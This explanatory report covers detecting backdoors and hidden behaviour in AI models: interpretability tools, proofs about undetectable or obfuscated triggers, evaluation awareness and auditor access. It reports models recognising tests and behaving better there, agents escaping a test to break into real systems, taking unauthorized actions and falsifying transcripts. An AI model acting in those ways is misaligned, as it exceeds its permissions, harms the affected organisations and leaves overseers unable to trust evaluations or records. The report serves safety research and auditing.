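Sparse autoencoders were most useful for suggesting what to ask. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with the best outside tools.

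The human blue team had useful information too, since its probes pointed to Cedar. It didn't rely on the probes because it couldn't confirm that they measured deception. That caution was reasonable, as the probes had also reacted to harmless quirks, but it left the team with worse evidence.

Better investigators should use more of the clues they find, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable. Skill seems to help less when the tool's output lacks the answer. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 ways of improving the investigator over about 25 hours, and its accuracy ended up only one or two points above that of the best existing tool. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each of their tools, but none of the tools began to help. They leave open whether the activations lack the link between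 cause and behavior or contain it in a form that current tools can't extract.

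## Mathematical limits on detecting backdoors

When a tool fails to find a hidden behavior, a better tool might still succeed, and only a proof can rule that out. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proved when a defender with a complete description of a model can recognize a trigger and when this is impossible.

Their defender does runtime detection, judging one input at a time. Checking a whole model for backdoors, without a particular input to judge, can be practically impossible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in some kinds of network and nobody can detect them in feasible computing time, even with all the weights and training data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026)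 proved a similar result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* for a restricted class of deeper networks, where even unlimited computing time would barely help detection.

### The backdoor game

In the game that Christiano and colleagues study, a model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 for every input. Both players know F, the class of functions the model could be.

1. The attacker picks an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
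2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f at x\*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender can also draw random inputs from D and see how the given function answers them, and must then say which pair it is.

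The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some defense strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. A confidence of 50% is no better than guessing, which wins half the time.

For the trading agent, let 1 mean honoring an order and 0 mean breaking it. The original function honors every order and the backdoored one breaks only order k, so with random order numbers ε is one in a million. The defender can run a copy of the agent on the incoming order to learn what the agent will do, but doesn't know whether the original would have done the same. A broken contract looks suspicious even without that knowledge, but a medical model's choice of one treatment over another may not.

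The attacker has to commit to the original agent f before the trigger is drawn at random, because an attacker who knew the trigger first could make the two cases look identical. Suppose every agent in F breaks exactly one order. An attacker who knew that the trigger was order k could choose an original agent that breaks k and a backdoored version that honors k and breaks some other random order. The defender receives either the original with a random order, which it almost certainly honors, or the backdoored version with k, which it also honors. Either way, the defender sees an agent with one exception and an unrelated order that it honors, so no strategy can beat guessing.

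The positive results cover only attacks that would work for a randomly drawn trigger. Real attackers pick their own triggers, so this restriction substantially favors the defender.

### VC dimension and the voting defense

The defender's chances depend on how varied the functions in F are. The usual measure of this variety is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F produce every possible pattern of answers.

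Suppose F contains the agent that honors every order and all the agents that break exactly one. For any single order, some agent honors it and some agent breaks it, so both patterns occur. For any two orders, only three of the four patterns occur, because no agent in F breaks both. The VC dimension of F is therefore 1. If agents may break up to ten orders, the VC dimension is 10, and if F contains every possible rule for a million order numbers, it is a million.

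Write d for the VC dimension. Theorem 4.1 gives the best confidence that a defender with unlimited computing time can reach as

1 − (a constant) × dε,

or 50% if that is higher. The theorem does not specify the constant, but the proof shows that the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, again with a floor of 50%.

For the trading agent with d = 1, the defender can win at least 99.9985% of the time. With d equal to a million, the upper limit is 50.00005%, barely better than guessing. The agent and its exception are the same in both cases, but the range of other agents it might have been is different. If every rule is possible, the attacker can start with an agent that honors or breaks each order at random and then reverse its answer at k. A reversed random answer is still random, so the other 999,999 answers don't help the defender detect the change.

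When d is small enough, the defender can win by voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the given model's answers.
2. Using only these examples, predict the answer at the suspicious input. A known learning method does this with an error rate of at most about d divided by the number of examples.
3. Repeat with fresh inputs many times and take the majority prediction.
4. If the majority disagrees with what the model actually answers, report a trigger.

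Each batch has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input the attacker changed. Most batches therefore match the original function, and the vote recovers its output.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker changes one input in a million. Each batch then has 200,000 examples, and a prediction from an unaffected batch is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With about 1,400 votes, the risk that too many batches include a changed input is below 0.1%. More votes make that risk as small as the defender likes, and the guarantee approaches 98.5%. The other bound is 99.95%, so the best possible defender errs somewhere between 0.05% and 1.5% of the time. For the same class, other values of ε give:

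| Inputs the attacker changes | Best confidence is at least | Best confidence is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

A rarer trigger is harder to detect in testing, because the tester has to wait for it to turn up. In this game it is easier to detect, because the defender already has the trigger, and a rarer one contaminates fewer of the examples that show how the original behaved.

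For large networks, the guarantee requires extremely rare triggers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the VC dimension of a common type of network grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times a logarithmic factor. For a network with a billion weights and 50 layers, this gives a VC dimension of about a trillion, leaving out the unknown constants. To guarantee 99% confidence, ε would have to be below about one in 1.5 quadrillion. A trigger at a fixed place among random tokens must be at least four tokens long to be that rare. Each vote would also need about 300 trillion examples.

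These figures are probably too pessimistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work, notes in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Where networks learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, a defense that works by learning should also need fewer.

### Defenders with limited computing time

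The running time of the learning method in the proof grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what an *efficient* defender can do, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ. They require this defender to succeed only when ε is small enough.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from random examples, an efficient defender can use that algorithm for the votes, so efficient learning implies efficient defense. The reverse doesn't always hold. One of the paper's counterexamples is a class of random-looking functions, each with one special-cased input written openly in its description. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but a defender can read the description and check whether the incoming input is the special one, as someone reading the trading agent's code would.

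An attacker can also hide the special case. A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates that compute "and", "or" and "not", and is essentially as expressive as a neural network. Theorem 5.5 covers all circuits of size up to a fixed power of the input length. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class, even if the attacker changes the circuit's output on a single input.

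The proof combines two cryptographic tools. One is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, so its outputs on other inputs don't help predict the output at the trigger. The other is an *indistinguishability obfuscator*, which scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behavior. Ordinary software can hide the trigger value k with a hash, but a reader can still see that the program checks for something, whereas an obfuscated circuit can hide the check as well.

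A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game. If every circuit in the class can be described in at most a million bits, the class has a VC dimension of at most a million. If the backdoor changes the answer on only one 100-bit input, ε is 2^−100, and by Theorem 4.1 the best defender errs less than once in 10^22 games. The circuit's description therefore contains enough information to recognize the trigger, but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

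Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input, each chosen based on the previous results, until it reaches an endpoint that gives the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most s endpoints. The defender counts the different tests applied to the incoming input and reports a trigger if this count, t, is large enough that 2^−t ≤ δ/s.

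The defense works because only a fraction 2^−t of inputs give the same t answers. If f and f\* disagree at x\*, they also disagree on every input that follows the same two paths as x\*. For such inputs to be rare, at least one of the paths must be long. A random input seldom takes a long path in the original tree, because that tree has few endpoints, so the long path is almost always in the backdoored tree. For 1,000 endpoints and δ of 1%, the defender reports any input that requires 17 or more questions. This wins at least 99% of the time if the attacker changes fewer than one input in ten billion.

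A tree version of the trading agent could check an order number one binary digit at a time. Half of all orders would differ from k at the first digit and need only one check, while order k would need about 20. The defender notices the long series of checks by running the tree once on the incoming order, without trying any others. Learning the tree would require many examples.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defense *mechanistic* because it uses the way the model computes its answer. They would like to find more defenses of this kind, but an example by Thomas Read shows one difficulty. Read wrote two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input, the trigger. When the backdoored formula runs on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for a gate receiving an unusual combination at the trigger would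 therefore find none. Rewriting the formula in another form exposes a part that is almost never active, but the defender would need to know which form to use.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Someone who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

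In a hypothetical case, a tax authority buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The developer has secretly arranged for the model to approve any filing with a small change, such as a particular way of abbreviating the street address, and sells this service to tax evaders. One existing defense is to average the model's answers over many inputs close to the suspicious one, but an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all of those inputs with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

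Goldwasser and colleagues instead calculate the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to ordinary ones. Suppose the correct price for shipping a parcel is $5 plus $2 per kilogram, and a pricing model gets this right except at 37 kilograms, where an attacker has made it charge nothing. The user asks for the price at 10 and 20 kilograms and gets $25 and $45. The straight line through these points gives the correct price at 37 kilograms, $79. The user can tolerate a few corrupted answers by repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median. Because the user never asks the model for its price at 37 kilograms, they don't find out whether it had a backdoor.

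The method saves effort when an input has many measurements; with only one, the user could easily work out the formula without the model. Learning a linear rule with n measurements from scratch takes at least on the order of n correctly labeled examples. The basic version of this method needs no labeled examples, and the number of queries it makes to the model doesn't depend on n. But it magnifies the model's ordinary errors. With 100 measurements, the guarantee requires the model's error on most inputs to be about 1/2,000 of the error the user can accept in the final answer.

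This defense lets the attacker choose the suspicious input, which the backdoor game does not, and it needs only black-box access. The user must know something about the correct answers and check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for answers that are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some rules on yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. For those rules, they can produce an entire clean model by finding which patterns matter in the suspect model and using trusted data to re-estimate their importance.

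Tax fraud may not follow a rule this simple, and most of what people ask language models to do does not. The method also works by correcting answers, so it is better suited to a model that gives advice than to an agent that has already taken the payment.

Two other papers also let the attacker choose the inputs, but they study inputs crafted to fool a model rather than planted backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) lets the defender reject a suspicious set of inputs, and proves that a defense then exists for every task with bounded VC dimension, even against an attacker with unlimited computing time. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that a defense that does extra computation after seeing the input can be stronger than any defense that publishes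 a fixed model. This is another reason to check inputs as they arrive.

### Networks from ordinary training

ARC studies backdoors because it is concerned about *deceptive alignment*, which could arise in a model that nobody has tampered with. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training because it reasons that this serves its own aims, and behaves differently when it sees signs that training is over. Those signs act as a trigger, and the training process takes the place of the attacker.

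The theorem on circuits shows that no efficient detection method can work on every circuit, but it doesn't show how often a method would work on the networks people actually train. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the precise cryptographic construction used in the theorem. However, ARC points out that trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still can't understand most of what they do. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt any claim that a detector works on all networks, but much weaker evidence that detection would fail on a particular network.

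The positive theorem also applies poorly to networks from ordinary training because of its voting defense, which trains new models on samples of the suspect model's answers. In the game, the votes recover the original function because the trigger is random and most samples miss it. In a network from ordinary training, the trigger depends on what the network has learned, and training new models could produce the same behavior again. The votes would then agree with the suspect model, and the defender would accept the input. The theorem's requirement that ε be small is probably not a problem, because training would tend to correct a deceptive model that often disagreed with a well-behaved one on training inputs.

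Unlike the defender in the game, the developer of a network can watch the whole training process. This might play a similar role to the attacker's secret key in the construction for circuits, which would let a defender easily recognize the trigger. In a more recent overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers writes that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights in this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to record structure as training adds it to the network, then use that record to estimate how often the network would fail catastrophically, without waiting to see a failure.

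Recognizing an individual trigger this way is further off. ARC hopes to detect when a model produces a good-looking answer for a different reason than usual, but according to the same overview, nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. A definition would have to distinguish a trigger from a harmless new input, since both can make a network compute its answer in an unusual way.

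## What safety analysis can conclude from observed behavior

No practical method can recognize every possible trigger, but a developer still has to decide whether to release a particular model. The developer usually has a large record of the model's behavior, and whether that record is sufficient evidence depends on how strong a claim the developer wants to make.

### Four claims about a model

| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Evidence needed | Could a dormant trigger make it false? |
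|---|---|---|
| The model did nothing bad in these tests | A complete and accurate record | No |
| Its rate of bad behavior on inputs like these is below some limit | Enough random tests from the same distribution | No, if the model treats tests like real use |
| The rate stays below some limit after an ordinary change of users | The same tests, plus knowledge of how the inputs will change | Yes, if the change makes the trigger more common |
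| The model will not behave badly on any input | A test of every input, or an understanding of the mechanism that covers every input | Yes |

Even the weakest claim can be wrong if nobody checks the whole record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth was found only when staff were collecting material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

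If an agent passes 3,000 random tests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. A dormant trigger doesn't invalidate this bound, because it allows for failures rarer than that.

When the users change, the limit can change too. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing, Q(x) its probability in later use, and b(x) the chance that the model behaves badly on it. If no input becomes more than c times as common, so that Q(x) ≤ cP(x) for every x, then

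Σ Q(x)b(x) ≤ c Σ P(x)b(x).

If c is 10, the limit of 0.1% becomes 1%. But if some later input had no chance of appearing in the tests, no value of c is large enough. The developer then has to allow for the agent behaving badly on every such input. If these inputs make up 2% of later use, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%, however many tests the developer ran.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out that, unless testers can try every input, no finite number of queries can establish the strongest claim without further assumptions. Developers don't usually make this claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. For unknown misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder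 to find and more harmful than the company expects. This difference in confidence is reasonable, since ordinary tests should reveal a pervasive fault but may miss a dormant trigger.

### When the condition is the test itself

A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently. This can invalidate even a claim about the rate of misbehavior, because if the model misbehaves only when it detects no test, the tests it detects will not show the misbehavior. Volkswagen designed its defeat devices to work this way, but a model could learn to do it without anyone intending it.

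More realistic tests help, but a well-informed model could still suspect it is being tested from the task alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use.

What a model writes is an unreliable measure of how often it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's finding that, when asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Someone who had read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

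Developers therefore also look at activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how the company trains a tool to describe activations in sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. The last figure suggests that the tool does not report suspicion everywhere, though Anthropic warns that its descriptions sometimes contain made-up details.

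The newest models recognize tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the system card (the developer's published report on a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, readings of the activations linked recognition of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card contains almost no information about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior.

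If a model can recognize some tests and behaves well in them for that reason, its test results are compatible with a wide range of misbehavior rates when it doesn't recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, recognizes 43% of them as tests, and always behaves well in those it recognizes. If the recognized tests are otherwise like the rest, the model would misbehave in about 1.8% of tests without that recognition. If it would have misbehaved in every test it recognized, the figure would be 44%.

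### Changing activations to measure the effect

Researchers can narrow that range by suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested and running the test again. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses an example from Anthropic in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from its activations. This suggests that recognizing the test had lowered the original score, but changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, so 8% is not necessarily the rate in real use. In a similar Anthropic experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the recognition made the model more willing to help people misuse it, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

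Other researchers have found smaller effects. Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of several open-weight models, and Donnelly and colleagues report that this changed the models' answers little, if at all. These results are compatible with the larger effects, because deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove its recognition that it is being tested.

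Suppression may also be incomplete. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights on invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each answer, which let them compare two ways of changing what the model believed:

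| How often the model wrote § | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 5.0% | 99.7% |
| Prompt says this is an evaluation | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| Prompt says this is not an evaluation | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Activations pushed towards evaluation | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| Activations pushed towards real use | 0.2% | 90.6% |

On exam questions, pushing the activations towards real use left the sign that the model recognized the test in nine out of ten answers. A developer who relied on this method could wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognized the test.

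They also tested whether existing tools could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. Over four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66, and the best activation oracle had 0.63. The Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, reached 0.72. These figures come from the best of many variants, so they probably overstate the tools' performance. The test also covered only one model, in which the sign mostly depended on whether the prompt was formatted like an exam question, not on whether the request seemed harmful.

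*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. This is less encouraging than it first appears because the prompts were labeled by where they came from, which is easier to detect than whether the model recognized them as tests.

A model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, with internet access deliberately enabled, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. According to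 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or recognition of the test. Both explanations fit this better behavior, but they imply different behavior in real use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated.

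### Evidence from how a model was made

Training records can be evidence about inputs that nobody has tested. Anthropic uses them alongside its tests to argue against pervasive misalignment. The *Risk Report* rates such misalignment as "somewhat unlikely" based on the particular training the models received, and separately gives the same rating based on Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. With added evidence from earlier models and from Anthropic's alignment assessment, it concludes that the misalignment is very unlikely. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, if models recognized the tests in all of these studies, the combined evidence would be weaker than it looks.

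Training data can also explain behavior that someone has already noticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic used descriptions of the model's activations to find the training data responsible. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that models scored as safer after learning how evaluations are designed, even when they never mentioned being tested. An auditor with the training data could check whether it included material about evaluation design.

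Finding an unknown trigger this way is much harder, since an attacker needs only a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions. An unplanned trigger may not come from any single document.

### How much auditors should see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that outside auditors need more than query access. With queries alone, they can't tell whether a model is harmless or a separate filter is blocking its harmful answers. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

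Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters conservatives and liberals differently. The paper argues that if nothing in the model's activations distinguishes the two kinds of user, that is better evidence against this kind of flattery than any set of polite answers. This evidence would still cover only the conversations the auditor examined, and the activations may contain a distinction that the auditor's tools can't find.

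The paper also recommends *outside-the-box access*, which means access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Using this access doesn't require the ability to interpret a neural network.

Developers may object that auditors could leak the weights or trade secrets. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* proposes safeguards. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, though some outputs might let them reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, or accept legal duties like those of financial auditors. The paper adds that employees who leave for a competitor may be a greater risk than auditors.

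Another objection is that Anthropic's tool takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens to describe a single activation. At 200 tokens per description, describing one activation for each token of a 10,000-token transcript would take two million tokens.

The tools also had an uneven record in the auditing games. Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic that looking inside models can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." In Anthropic's own auditing game, investigators who had Anthropic's descriptions of a model's activations found its hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Investigators without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time. Despite this improvement, a model that passed such an audit could easily still have a hidden motivation.

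*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works on any kind of system, carries fewer risks, and shows what the system actually does. The last argument is weaker for a model that recognizes tests. Inspection tools have a poor record, so a clean inspection is not proof of safety. That record is still a weak reason to refuse access, since an inspection that finds one real trigger is useful even if most find nothing.

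### What auditors get now

Much of auditors' access today depends on agreements with developers. After AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating on site. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even investigators with on-site access can therefore be limited to a behavioral record that the agents have partly falsified.

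In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose a more regular arrangement in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of the developer's models. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to arranging outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions. OpenAI (2026) published a framework describing how its practices fit both the act and the code. It has also supported two further California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

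### Safety cases and internal monitors

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it hard to match the rigor of aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from two months later, describes a practice in which a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

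Analysts can state in a safety case which of the four claims it relies on and what would make that claim false. They can also claim that monitoring will detect bad behavior when it happens, rather than make a claim about every input, but then they need evidence that the monitoring works. AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

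In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company already runs, but are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. The need for these tools is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence that a monitor worked on one model may therefore not carry over to the next.
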